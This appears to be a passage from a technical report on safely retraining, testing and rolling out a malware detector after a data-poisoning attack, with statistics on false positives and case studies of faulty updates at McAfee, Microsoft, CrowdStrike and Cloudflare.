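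For malware, the best evidence comes from Ghiani and colleagues' experiments with incremental updates. They used the ELSA dataset of 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious, and the TESSERACT dataset of more than 230,000 apps from 2014 to 2018. They updated their detectors with three months of apps at a time. They tested a simple linear model and a small neural network on Drebin features and, for ELSA, also on features that describe how an app's system calls relate to each other. They also tested a larger neural network that takes the app's code as input.

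On ELSA, each update typically made the small neural network with Drebin features miss about 3% of malware that the old model had caught, and the linear model about 6%. These are percentages of all malware in the test set, so they would be slightly higher as percentages of the malware the old model had caught. Updates caused new false alarms far less often, usually on less than 0.5% of harmless apps. Keeping all the old training data cut the small network's rate of newly missed malware from 3.2% to 1.2%.

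Old malware still matters on Android because a few families stay active for years and keep producing variants. The team should look at which files' verdicts flipped as well as how many, since failing to detect one active family could be worse than missing fifty that have disappeared. It can write detection rules for the files that are no longer detected.

### A training penalty that reduces lost detections

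Yan and colleagues developed positive-congruent training to reduce negative flips, and Ghiani and colleagues applied it to malware. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss whenever the new model's output differs from the old model's. For each training sample, the penalty is

*λ* × (*α* + *β* × *c*) × ½‖*f*_new(*x*) − *f*_old(*x*)‖²

where *c* is 1 if the old model labelled the sample correctly and 0 if it didn't, and *λ* sets the overall strength. Ghiani and colleagues used *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5. A sample that the old model got right therefore has a weight of 1.5, and one that it got wrong has a weight of 1.

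The next table compares updates with and without the penalty when the detector trains only on the newest apps. The last row uses apps from the current and later periods, while the other rows use apps from the current and past periods.

| Detector and test data | Malware flips without penalty | With penalty | Malware caught without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ELSA | 3.2% | 1.1% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
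| Small network, TESSERACT | 2.9% | 1.8% | 84.9% | 81.3% |
| Larger network, ELSA | 7.1% | 3.4% | 76.3% | 63.9% |
| Small network, later TESSERACT apps | 2.1% | 0.8% | 70.8% | 61.9% |

Ghiani and colleagues fairly summarize the penalty as roughly halving the flips, but it also makes the detector catch less malware, and for the larger network the drop is severe. Part of the reduction in flips may even come from this drop, because a detector can't stop catching malware that it never caught. The penalty was worthwhile for the small network on ELSA, but a vendor with the larger network would probably do better without it.

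### Why the poisoned model is a bad reference

After an attack, the old model is poisoned, so keeping the new model close to it could plausibly preserve the poison. This is inferred from the formula, since no experiment seems to have tested it.

Suppose the training data includes a malware file with the trigger, correctly labelled "malicious". Setting *α* = 1 still pulls the new model towards the poisoned model's wrong answer for this file. If the poisoned model's outputs are 3 for "harmless" and −3 for "malicious", it gives the file a 0.2% chance of being malicious. With *λ* = 1, the combined loss for this file alone is lowest when the new model puts that chance at 1.7%, so the new model would still let the malware through. With *λ* = 0.1, the figure is about 67%. In a real detector, the other training files would also affect the answer, but a strong penalty clearly makes the poison's effect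 harder to remove.

Setting *α* to zero removes this problem for correctly labelled files, but it doesn't help with poisoned files the team missed. Those files are still labelled "harmless", and the poisoned model predicts that label, so the formula treats the prediction as correct and gives them the extra weight *β*. The penalty would then increase the influence of the samples the team most needs the new model to ignore.

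The last clean version is a safer reference for training because it can't pass on a trigger it never learned. However, it will bias the new detector towards outdated answers on recent malware. If the new detector misses too much malware as a result, the team can weaken the penalty or leave it out.

The team can still use the poisoned model to measure negative flips, because comparing verdicts doesn't change the replacement. It should compare the replacement with the last clean version and the poisoned model on files whose labels it trusts. The first comparison shows which long-standing detections the replacement has lost, and the second shows which detections of newer malware it has lost.

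## Testing for false positives before release

A replacement detector that catches all of the attacker's malware can still do serious harm if it quarantines software that customers need. A team is more likely to release such a detector after an attack than during a routine update, even if no poisoned training data remains.

One possible reason for false positives is that the team discarded everything a suspicious source supplied, including harmless files the new detector needed to learn from. Suppose the original data had 3,000 malicious and 2,000 harmless files compressed with the same packer, a tool that shrinks programs and hides their contents. If 1,900 of the harmless files came from the discarded source, the malicious share of packed files rises from 60% to 97%, and the new detector may learn to treat the packer itself as a sign of malware.

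The old threshold won't suit the new model, because a retrained model might score ten times as many harmless files above it. If a few of the files that the replacement must catch score just below the threshold, the team may want to lower it or give the attacker's files extra weight in training. Extra weight is risky when the trigger consists of features that are common in harmless software, as in Shan and colleagues' malware experiment, because the detector may start to treat those features as suspicious wherever they appear.

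### How rare false positives have to be

Harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones, so a low false-positive rate can still produce more false alarms than correct ones. Take a fleet that judges 100 million files a day, 10,000 of them malicious, with a detector that catches 95% of the malicious files. If *π* is the malicious share of all files, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

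*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The detector raises 9,500 correct alarms a day whatever its false-positive rate, but the number of false alarms varies enormously.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999,900 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 99,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 48.7% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 100 | 99.0% |

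Catching more malware barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only 9.1% of alarms would be correct even if the detector caught every malicious file.

Error rates that look good in research can therefore be far too high for a product. Ghiani and colleagues' updates usually caused new false alarms on less than 0.5% of harmless apps, but a 0.5% rate on this fleet would mean about 500,000 new false alarms a day.

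A much higher false positive rate is acceptable when a detector checks fewer items. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a detector for intruders who search a company's directory of users and computers. The researchers chose a threshold that kept false positives to an average of about one per customer per day. In one round, the detector caught 57% of malicious items and flagged 8% of harmless ones. At about one false positive a day, the 8% rate implies that it checked only about a dozen harmless items per customer per day. The same 8% rate would produce eight million false positives a day across the antivirus fleet.

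### How many clean files a test needs

It takes a very large test to verify a rate of one in a million. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent harmless files produce no false positives is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a perfect result satisfies

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three, and it is also the source of the limit for tests with attack files. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below one in a million, the team needs three million clean files without a single false positive. With only 10,000 files, a perfect result is still compatible with about 30,000 false alarms a day on the example fleet.

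The detector has to be considerably better than the target to pass such a test. If its actual false positive rate were exactly one in a million, it would flag at least one of the three million files 95% of the time. It passes more often than it fails only if its rate is below about one in 4.3 million. A team willing to accept one false positive needs a bigger test, with about 4.7 million files, to support the same conclusion.

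Files in a real collection aren't independent, because many of them are versions of the same program. Suppose that three million files consist of 60,000 programs in 50 versions each, and that the detector always gives every version of a program the same verdict. The team has run only 60,000 independent tests, and finding no false positives shows only that the false-positive rate is below one in 20,000, which could still mean 5,000 false alarms a day.

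As with the attack files, the team should keep some clean files aside for one last test.

### Why one error can hit every machine

A false positive rate that counts each file once ignores prevalence, the number of machines that have the file. Suppose a team tests two detectors for a fleet of two million machines. One flags three obscure utilities, each installed on 50 machines. The other flags one file that is part of Windows. The second detector has a third as many false positives, but it could disable all two million machines, while the first affects at most 150.

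The team should therefore weight each false positive by how many machines have the file and how badly a machine would work without it. Common files are fairly easy to protect, because the team can test all of them rather than a sample. The rule of three matters more for the huge number of rare files, which no team can collect in full.

### Checking verified harmless files

Nobody seems to have published a trial of pre-release checks on a detector rebuilt after poisoning. The case for these checks rests on how detectors work, studies of unpoisoned detectors, and security updates that went wrong.

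The team can start by expanding the collection of trusted harmless files that it used when testing for the poison. It should add more common programs, the system files from every supported operating system version, and everything else that the product can remove, such as shortcuts, scripts and certificates. Some products also inspect running programs, so besides scanning stored files, the team needs complete test machines with each supported combination of operating system and security product.

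The collection may contain poisoned files. Suppose the attacker got 30 malicious files with the trigger into a collection of three million. A good replacement flags all 30, so its false-positive rate appears to be one in 100,000, ten times the target. If the team then raises the threshold until those files pass, the detector will again miss malicious files with the trigger. Analysts should examine flagged files by hand before counting them as errors, which is manageable for 30 files.

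Poisoning can also keep harmless files out of the collection. Lan and colleagues got antivirus engines to flag harmless apps. A team that accepts only files no engine flags would leave those apps out, so it would not find out whether the new detector flags them too.

When the detector flags a harmless program, the quickest fix is to exempt that exact file. The exemption doesn't correct the model, though, so the detector may flag the program's next version. A few exemptions are reasonable in an emergency, but a team that needs hundreds should retrain the detector or change the threshold.

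Even a clean collection will lack most of the software that customers write for themselves, and anything released since the team last updated it.

### Resetting the threshold

The team can use part of the clean collection to choose a new threshold, but it needs other files to check the result. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) criticises earlier malware studies for choosing the threshold on the same test files they used to report the false-positive rate. If a threshold is set to flag one in a thousand clean test files, the rate measured on those files will be one in a thousand, even if the detector flags far more of other clean files.

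A simple way to set a threshold is to use the highest score that the detector gives to any harmless file in a calibration set. If the set has *N* files and new files resemble them, the chance that the next harmless file scores higher is

1/(*N* + 1)

because each of the *N* + 1 files is equally likely to have the highest score. With a million files, the detector would raise an average of about 100 false alarms a day on the example fleet. If the team trusts only 10,000 files after the attack, the same method gives about 10,000 false alarms a day. An unlucky choice of calibration files could make either figure about three times as high.

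*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) shows this effect in intrusion detectors that analyse how programs, files and network connections on a computer affect each other. Cutting the calibration data for one model raised its median number of false positives from 2 to 464, although the model and its scores on the test data stayed the same. A team that has just discarded much of its data could face the same problem.

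More calibration data won't help with activity unlike anything in that data. For another model in the study, most false alerts came from network connections that were new to it. The detectors also rated each item by its highest score over a period, and a longer period gives a harmless item more chances to score high, so a threshold based on one day may be too low for a week.

After raising the threshold, the team should test the detector on the attack files again, since it may now miss some of them. If it misses only a few, adding detection rules for those files is probably better than lowering the threshold for every file in the fleet.

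### Replaying recent traffic

In a replay, the team runs the new detector on files, messages or events that customers' systems recently handled. This covers the software that people actually use, including in-house programs that no collection contains. The team can proceed as follows:

1. Take the stored items from a recent period, such as the past week, and remove duplicates while recording how many machines had each one.
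2. Run the new detector and the one now in use on all of them.
3. List the items that only the new detector flags.
4. Sort the list by number of machines, and have analysts start at the top.

The detector now in use may be poisoned, so some items on the list will be malware that it missed and that the replacement is supposed to catch. The number of items is therefore not the number of false positives.

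In September 2026, WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) reported that Safe Links, the link checker in Microsoft Defender, was marking ordinary Google links as malware because of a classification error. A replay would probably have caught the error, because almost any sample of recent messages would contain links to Google. A collection of clean files contains no links, so testing on one would have missed it.

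Replay can only test what the vendor has stored. For many files, the vendor may have only a fingerprint, to protect privacy or save space. An attacker can also make malware look like a popular program by sending fake telemetry, as Batchelder and Jia warned, so analysts shouldn't assume an item is harmless just because many machines seem to have it.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the team runs the new detector on live data and records its verdicts without acting on them, while the existing protection stays in place. Unlike a replay, this tests the detector on customers' current files and with the software on their machines. For a cloud model, the vendor can score each incoming item with both the existing detector and the new one.

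Some Microsoft Defender rules have an audit mode that works similarly. When a rule in this mode matches some activity, Windows records the event but doesn't block it. Microsoft warns that administrators sometimes forget to switch a rule back after testing, and then wonder why it isn't blocking anything. A team that uses shadow mode should set an end date and check afterwards that the new detector is acting on what it detects.

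The example fleet checks three million files in about 43 minutes, but a trial that short wouldn't be useful because most of the files are copies of the same programs. Some software runs only at certain times, so a five-day trial that starts on the 10th would miss a payroll program that runs on the last day of the month. A longer trial is more likely to include such programs, but it leaves the fleet with only interim protection for more days. A team that can't wait could release the detector with automatic quarantine switched off for programs that the trial didn't cover.

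Shadow mode doesn't remove files, so it can't test what happens when the product does. It can still cause harm if the detector runs on customers' machines, because faulty software can crash a computer without flagging anything, as happened in the CrowdStrike outage of 2024.

### Blocking action against critical files

As a last safeguard, the team can stop the product from quarantining or deleting certain files, even if the detector flags them. This doesn't reduce false alarms, but it prevents the worst damage from them.

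The block should recognise a file by its cryptographic fingerprint or its publisher's valid digital signature. If it relied on names, an attacker could protect malware by naming it after a Windows program. If the block uses a list of fingerprints, the team has to update the list whenever the operating system changes and guard it as carefully as the training data, because any malware on it would be safe from removal.

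Some malware infects real system files. An infected file no longer matches its fingerprint, but deleting it could still stop the machine from working. The product should alert a person or replace the file with a clean copy.

The block doesn't help with files that nobody thought to list. A hospital's scheduling program may matter more to the hospital than most Windows files do, but the vendor is unlikely to know about it. Customers should be able to add their own entries.

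### Faulty updates to McAfee and Microsoft products

The best-documented failures happened without a poisoning attack, and the three described here involved faulty detection rules rather than retrained models. They are still useful evidence about testing, because a rule or a model that wrongly flags something important can make a product remove it.

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update to detect malware called W32/Wecorl.a. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the update also flagged svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run many of its services, according to US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010). Affected computers restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections. Universities, hospitals and businesses across the United States reported problems, according to the news agency AFP's *McAfee* (2010).

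McAfee blamed a recent change to its test environment. In a notice to corporate customers, quoted in Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*, the company said that its tests had not included Service Pack 3 with version 8.7 of its business antivirus product. Jason (2010), a customer who attended a talk by a McAfee engineer, reported in *Follow-up* that an employee had changed the test setup to match that of a government customer, and nobody had restored the standard one. This account is second-hand, but it fits what the company said.

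McAfee said the fault affected less than 0.5% of its business customers, but a security expert told Dark Reading that Sweden's largest local telephone company had reported 17,000 disabled machines. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* cites an estimate of 30 minutes of manual work per computer, which comes to 8,500 hours for that company.

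Testing on complete machines with the missing combination would very likely have caught the error. A scan of stored files might have missed it, since customers who had turned off process scanning were unaffected. Shadow mode would probably have exposed it within hours, because Service Pack 3 was so common. If every test had missed the error, a block on quarantining Windows files could still have kept the machines running.

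McAfee promised additional tests for updates that affect critical system files. It also said, in an apology reproduced in Yam's *McAfee Apologizes for Win XP Antivirus Meltdown*, that its cloud service would use an extensive list of such files to prevent false positives. A list in the cloud can't protect a machine without a connection, so a copy on each machine would be safer. According to Jason, the company also planned a laboratory to test updates on copies of customers' standard installations. This would help catch false positives on in-house software, which a vendor's own collection usually lacks.

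On 13 January 2023, Microsoft Defender deleted harmless files because one of its rules matched them after an update. The rule was meant to stop macros in Office documents from calling certain Windows functions. Most of the deleted files were shortcuts, the small files that open programs from the desktop or Start menu. Any application's shortcuts could be affected, not just those for Office, according to a copy of Microsoft's notice posted by the service provider AppRiver. Microsoft's *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) explains that only customers who had the rule in block mode lost files. The corrected update stopped the deletions but didn't restore the shortcuts.

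Shadow mode is the check most likely to have caught this. Woodgate published searches that customers could run on their logs to list affected files and count affected devices. If Microsoft had first run the changed rule in audit mode on a sample of ordinary computers, the same searches would have shown it matching large numbers of shortcuts. Testing against a collection of clean files would have worked only if the collection included shortcuts as well as programs. A list of critical files probably wouldn't have helped, because Windows runs without shortcuts.

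A 2026 case is closer to what might happen after a poisoning attack, because Microsoft was trying to protect customers quickly from material that attackers were already using. DigiCert issues certificates that let Windows check who published a program or runs a website. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that DigiCert had revoked 60 certificates after a security incident, including several tied to a malware campaign. Microsoft then added logic to Defender to detect potentially malicious certificates, but the logic was too broad.

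After an update on 30 April, Defender also flagged legitimate DigiCert root certificates, which Windows uses to check the other certificates DigiCert issues, and removed them from some machines. Some organisations believed the infection was real and rebuilt entire systems. Hanspal (2026) of DigiCert wrote in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* that Microsoft had confirmed an error in its detection logic and that nobody had compromised the certificates.

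Running the update on a few ordinary Windows machines would probably have revealed the problem. A test collection of only files could have missed it, because Defender had flagged entries in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. An Azerbaijani government security notice, *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware* (2026), lists two root certificates whose entries Defender quarantined. A block on removing critical items would have kept both entries in place if it covered the registry as well as files.

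## Rolling out the new detector in stages

A detector that has passed every test can still crash machines or quarantine software that the team never tried it on. The team can limit the harm by releasing the detector to a few systems first, watching what happens, and then updating the rest in larger and larger groups. The evidence for this approach comes from faulty updates unrelated to poisoning, vendors' descriptions of how they release updates, and official guidance.

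### What a signature proves

Before releasing an update, a vendor signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The product on each customer's machine uses a matching public key to check that the update came from someone with the secret key and that nobody has changed it since. *Microsoft AMDR*, from the security vendor WatchGuard, describes a typical rule. WatchGuard's products never install a program or detection file package whose signature or fingerprint fails to match.

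Signing stops an attacker who controls a download server or a customer's network from substituting a different detector. It doesn't protect against poisoned training data, because the attacker poisons the data before the vendor signs the detector and so doesn't need the signing key. In the earlier example, the vendor would have signed the clean version 41 and the poisoned version 42 with the same key, and customers' machines would have accepted both.

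Version 42 also keeps its valid signature after the team withdraws it, so anyone able to send an old package to a machine could reinstall the poisoned model. To prevent this, the product should refuse any version on a list of withdrawn versions that the vendor signs and updates, but still accept the earlier version the team has chosen for rollback. If the attacker broke into the vendor's systems and didn't just upload files to a feed, the team also has to find out whether the attacker could have used the signing key. If so, the team needs a new key before it releases anything.

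### From a canary to the whole fleet

CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), joint guidance from US and Australian agencies, recommends that a vendor's own staff use an update first. The vendor then sends it to a canary, a small group of customers' systems that should expose any faults before most customers can run into them. If the canary stays healthy, the vendor updates the remaining systems one deployment ring at a time. A deployment ring is a group of systems that get an update together. A fleet of a million machines might follow this schedule:

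| Hours after release | Machines with the new detector | Wait before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 (1%) | 4 hours |
| 4 | 100,000 (10%) | 8 hours |
| 12 | 500,000 (50%) | 12 hours |
| 24 | 1,000,000 (100%) | None |

Microsoft releases its monthly Defender updates more slowly. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes weeks of testing and a first release to the company's own staff and millions of internal devices. The update then goes to customers in the beta and preview channels, before Microsoft extends it in steps from 10% to 100% of everyone else.

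A vendor with a cloud detector can send a small share of requests to the new model. Choosing that share by customer makes sense, since otherwise two machines in the same office could get different verdicts on the same program.

During each wait, the team compares updated machines with similar ones that still have the old detector. It should watch:

- crashes, failed restarts and machines that stop reporting
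- processor load and the time each scan takes
- the files that the new detector quarantines, sorted by how many machines have them
- complaints, and files that users restore from quarantine
- whether the detector still flags a harmless test file that every version should flag

As in a replay, some of the quarantined files will be malware that the poisoned detector missed, so analysts have to check the most common ones by hand. The test file is meant to catch a detector that has stopped working without causing crashes or complaints, such as a malware model that gives every file a score of zero.

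CISA, FBI and ACSC recommend a written playbook that includes limits for acceptable error rates, and suggest that a team may need an automatic way to halt a rollout. The team should probably have that automatic halt, because a fault can spread through a whole ring while someone reads an alert. A person should still approve each move to a larger ring.

Rolling back a routine update means reinstalling the previous version, but after a poisoning attack that version may be the poisoned detector with no extra protection. The team therefore has to specify exactly what the update system should restore, such as the last clean version, or the poisoned model together with the rule for its trigger. The team should test the rollback before the rollout begins. Microsoft also advises caution when rolling back a large group of devices, and the team can use the same rings in reverse if the fault isn't doing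 serious damage.

### How large the canary has to be

If a fault affects a share *p* of machines and the canary consists of *n* machines chosen at random, the chance that at least one canary has the fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

A fault that affects one machine in 10,000 has only a 9.5% chance of appearing among 1,000 canaries. The 10,000 canaries in the example schedule raise the chance to 63%, and by the rule of three, it takes 30,000 to reach 95%. Later rings therefore also serve as tests. If the canaries miss the fault, the ring of 100,000 machines will almost certainly expose it, with about ten machines affected.

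The formula gives the chance that the fault occurs in the canary, but the team still has to notice it. The number of machines connected to the security company CrowdStrike normally varies by about 1% from week to week. A fault that knocks out one machine in 10,000 would not show up in that total, so the team needs crash reports that identify the detector as the cause. False positives can be even harder to notice. If only one affected customer in ten complains, the effective value of *p* falls to one in 100,000, and a canary of 30,000 machines has a 26% chance of producing a complaint.

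The canaries also have to resemble the rest of the fleet. David Weston, who leads operating-system security at Microsoft, says in CRN's *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices* that a poor mix of machines leads to false assumptions about location and hardware. Suppose the new detector quarantines a program that runs on 5,000 of the million machines. If the vendor picks 1,000 canaries at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one runs the program. Canaries drawn only from the vendor's own staff, or from customers who enjoy trying new features, might not include any of those machines.

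A longer wait can make up for a small canary if the fault occurs at random. Suppose it occurs once per 10,000 machine-hours on average. With 1,000 canaries, the team has a 33% chance of seeing it within four hours and a 91% chance within a day. But no number of canaries will reveal a once-a-month fault in four hours, which is one reason to use shadow mode beforehand.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, in what Channel Dive calls the largest IT outage in history. The outage affected airlines, banks and hospitals, among others. The cause was a faulty detection rule, not poisoned data or a new model. The case is still useful because CrowdStrike published a detailed account of how the update got through its tests.

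CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, the software that runs on customers' machines, receives two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor contain program code and AI models. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of rules for detecting suspicious behaviour, to respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes these rules as separate from its AI models.

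In February 2024, sensor version 7.11 introduced a new kind of rule for attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. These rules had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. A rule that required something specific in the 21st field would make the sensor look for a value that didn't exist.

CrowdStrike's tests missed the fault because none of them included a rule that required the sensor to read the 21st field. All the rules in its 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in that field, so they accepted anything there. The new kind of rule also passed a stress test on 5 March. CrowdStrike then released four of these rules to customers in March and April, and they all worked, but none of them used the 21st field either.

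On 19 July it released two more rules, and one of them did require something specific in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had checked both rules, but it was built to expect 21 values from the sensor, which supplied only 20. The sensor read past the end of its list and treated whatever it found there as a memory address. Because the sensor was running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, this crashed Windows itself.

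Microsoft's certification tests didn't help either, because CrowdStrike ran each new sensor version through them with the rules that existed at the time, so the tests didn't cover rules it released later.

CrowdStrike released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes the update reached millions of machines, because the company sent new rules to all customers at once. It already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind, but that choice didn't apply to the rules, so customers with an older sensor still got the faulty rule if the sensor was version 7.11 or later.

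A canary would almost certainly have prevented most of the damage. The fault could crash any Windows machine with an affected sensor the next time Windows reported pipe activity to the sensor, so a handful of canaries would probably have revealed it within minutes. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rule to 1% of machines, the outage might have affected about 80,000 computers.

CrowdStrike's changes addressed each of the failures:

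| What went wrong | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|
| The number of fields and the number of values didn't match | Its build software checks that they match, and the sensor now supplies 21 values |
| The sensor read past the end of the list | The sensor checks the length of the list first |
| Tests used only wildcards in the 21st field | Tests try something specific in every field |
| The Content Validator expected 21 values | New checks compare each rule with what the sensor really supplies |
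| CrowdStrike relied on earlier tests of the same kind of rule | It tests every new rule before release |
| All customers got new rules at once | New rules go to a canary and then through deployment rings, with a wait at each step |

It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive new rules, and hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

A replacement detector could fail in a similar way if its input features differ from those extracted by the software on customers' machines. This could easily happen when a team rebuilds from an old checkpoint, because the feature list may have changed since. Before release, the team should test the new model with every version of the extraction software customers use, on files that together contain a real value for every feature.

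### A faulty file for Cloudflare's bot detector

An outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for other websites, involved a trained detector more directly. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot, and the model depends on a file that lists its features. Cloudflare refreshed this file every few minutes and sent it to its entire network so that the detector could keep up with attackers (Cloudflare, 2025).

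On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the model's feature file with duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software could handle at most 200. The file exceeded that limit and the software failed, so visitors to many websites saw error pages. There was no attack and no change to the training data.

On an older version of Cloudflare's software, the file caused no errors. The detector gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked large numbers of real people. A team that watched only for crashes would have missed this.

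Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. Another team was gradually updating the database, so for a while the system produced good and bad files more or less at random. The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after the company stopped producing new files and restored an old one. A security team that had just confirmed a poisoning attack would be even more likely to blame the attacker for a fault the team had caused itself. It should avoid changing the systems that feed the detector during a rollout, and record every change it does make.

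Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare rushed out a change to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. The change caused another outage, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Both times, the company had sent a change to its whole network within seconds to stay ahead of attackers.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company had built a system that releases most such changes in stages and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. If the bot detector can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. The company says a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That's plausible, but it is Cloudflare's own assessment. A vendor that copies this design after a poisoning attack has to make sure the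 old file or model isn't poisoned.

### Microsoft's rules for security vendors

Microsoft now requires security vendors that work with it to roll out updates in stages. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes a meeting that September where the company and these vendors discussed shared deployment practices. The meeting led to version 3.0 of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, the company's programme for antivirus vendors. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), members must release updates gradually, use deployment rings, monitor the results and test their incident response plans.

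The rules took effect on 1 April 2025. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) links them to the right to sign antivirus drivers for Windows, so vendors have a strong reason to comply. Weston told CRN in 2025 that dozens of vendors had met the requirements and that those that couldn't would lose their partner status. CrowdStrike says it has met all the requirements. The programme had roughly 100 members in March 2026, according to Channel Dive.

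It's hard to judge how demanding the rules are because members sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Microsoft's published membership criteria mention code signing and yearly independent tests but no ring sizes or waiting times. CISA, the FBI and ACSC also leave these to each vendor. Their guidance is advisory and covers software in general, with nothing specific to trained models.

Microsoft has also given security vendors a way to run more of their software outside the Windows kernel, so a crash is less likely to bring down the whole machine. Microsoft announced the platform's general release in *What's next* on 17 November 2026. CrowdStrike plans to adopt it in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027, alongside its existing kernel software. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to have their first products ready by the end of 2026, and several others are due in the first half of 2027.

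Moving security products out of the kernel should make another crash like CrowdStrike's less likely, but it does little about false positives. As Weston pointed out, a product outside the kernel can still delete a system file because of a bad detection rule, and the machine may then fail to start. A staged rollout limits the harm from both crashes and false positives.

### What a slower rollout costs

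The new detector should go out quickly because every machine stays exposed to the trigger until it gets it. Microsoft makes a related argument about its detection updates, which it may release several times a day. It says customers need these updates too often to put them through the monthly process, although it still releases them gradually and can correct mistakes through the cloud within minutes. A replacement for a poisoned detector is too urgent to wait weeks, but too large a change to treat like a daily update.

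In the example schedule, the downside of waiting can be estimated by counting the hours machines spend on the old detector. During the first four hours, 990,000 machines still have it, which comes to 3.96 million machine-hours. The next eight hours add 7.2 million and the last twelve add 6 million, for a total of 17.16 million.

Now suppose that 1% of updates disable every machine they reach, and that the canary always reveals this before the next step. Releasing an update to all one million machines at once causes an average of 10,000 outages per update. Releasing it first to a canary of 10,000 machines reduces that average to 100, a difference of 9,900 outages.

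The number of additional compromises the delay allows depends on the attacker. If the new detector would prevent one compromise per ten million machine-hours, the delay allows about 1.7 compromises, and staging is clearly better unless a compromise does more harm than about 5,800 outages. If the new detector would prevent one per 10,000 machine-hours, the delay allows 1,716, and staging is better only if a compromise does less than 5.8 times as much harm as an outage. It isn't safe to assume that, because McAfee's faulty update in 2010 took an estimated half an hour of work per machine to repair, while an intruder on one server may steal a whole company's data.

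The higher rate means 100 extra compromises an hour across the fleet, which would be a mass attack in progress. Most cases would probably fall between the two rates. In the earlier rollback example, the poisoned model missed 95 triggered files a day. If that fleet has a million machines, the new detector misses only five of those 95 files, and every miss leads to a compromise, the delay would lead to about 64 extra compromises. An interim rule for the trigger would reduce this number further.

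Even in a mass attack, the team could update the canary, wait two hours and then update everyone else, instead of staging the rollout over a full day or not at all. The next table compares the options at the higher rate.

| Schedule | Machine-hours on the old detector | Extra compromises | Expected outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1%, then everyone after 2 hours | 1.98 million | 198 | 100 |
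| 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% over 24 hours | 17.16 million | 1,716 | 100 |

The two-hour version avoids just as many outages as the full schedule, as long as the fault appears within two hours. CrowdStrike's would have. More generally, let *q* be the chance that an update disables every machine, *r* the number of compromises per machine-hour that the new detector would prevent, and *c* the harm of a compromise relative to an outage. Holding back the rest of the fleet for *w* hours while the canary runs is worthwhile if

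*q* > *w* × *r* × *c*

The acceptable wait doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, because the trade-off is the same for each machine that waits. For example, suppose an update has a one in 1,000 chance of disabling every machine, attackers compromise one machine per 10,000 machine-hours, and a compromise is five times as bad as an outage. The wait should then be under two hours. If the rate were one compromise per ten million machine-hours, the wait could be up to 2,000 hours.

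The 1% figure for *q* is too high for routine updates. At that rate, a vendor that released three a day would disable its whole fleet about once a month. A rebuilt detector is riskier than a routine update, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Longer waits are useful mainly for catching faults that take time to appear. If one update in 1,000 disabled every machine that had it when a nightly job ran ten hours after release, the two-hour schedule would have updated the whole fleet by then, and the expected number of outages would be 1,000. The full schedule would have updated only 100,000 machines, so the expected number would be 100. The full schedule therefore avoids 900 expected outages, but it adds 15.18 million machine-hours on the old detector. Those hours would lead to 1.5 more compromises at the lower rate and 1,518 more at the higher one.

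Waiting longer is less useful for catching rare faults. A fault that disables one machine in 10,000 can affect only 100 machines in this fleet, however quickly the team releases the update. The exception is a fault that hits interdependent machines, such as every computer in one hospital. It's better to include a few machines from such places in the canary than to delay the update for everyone.

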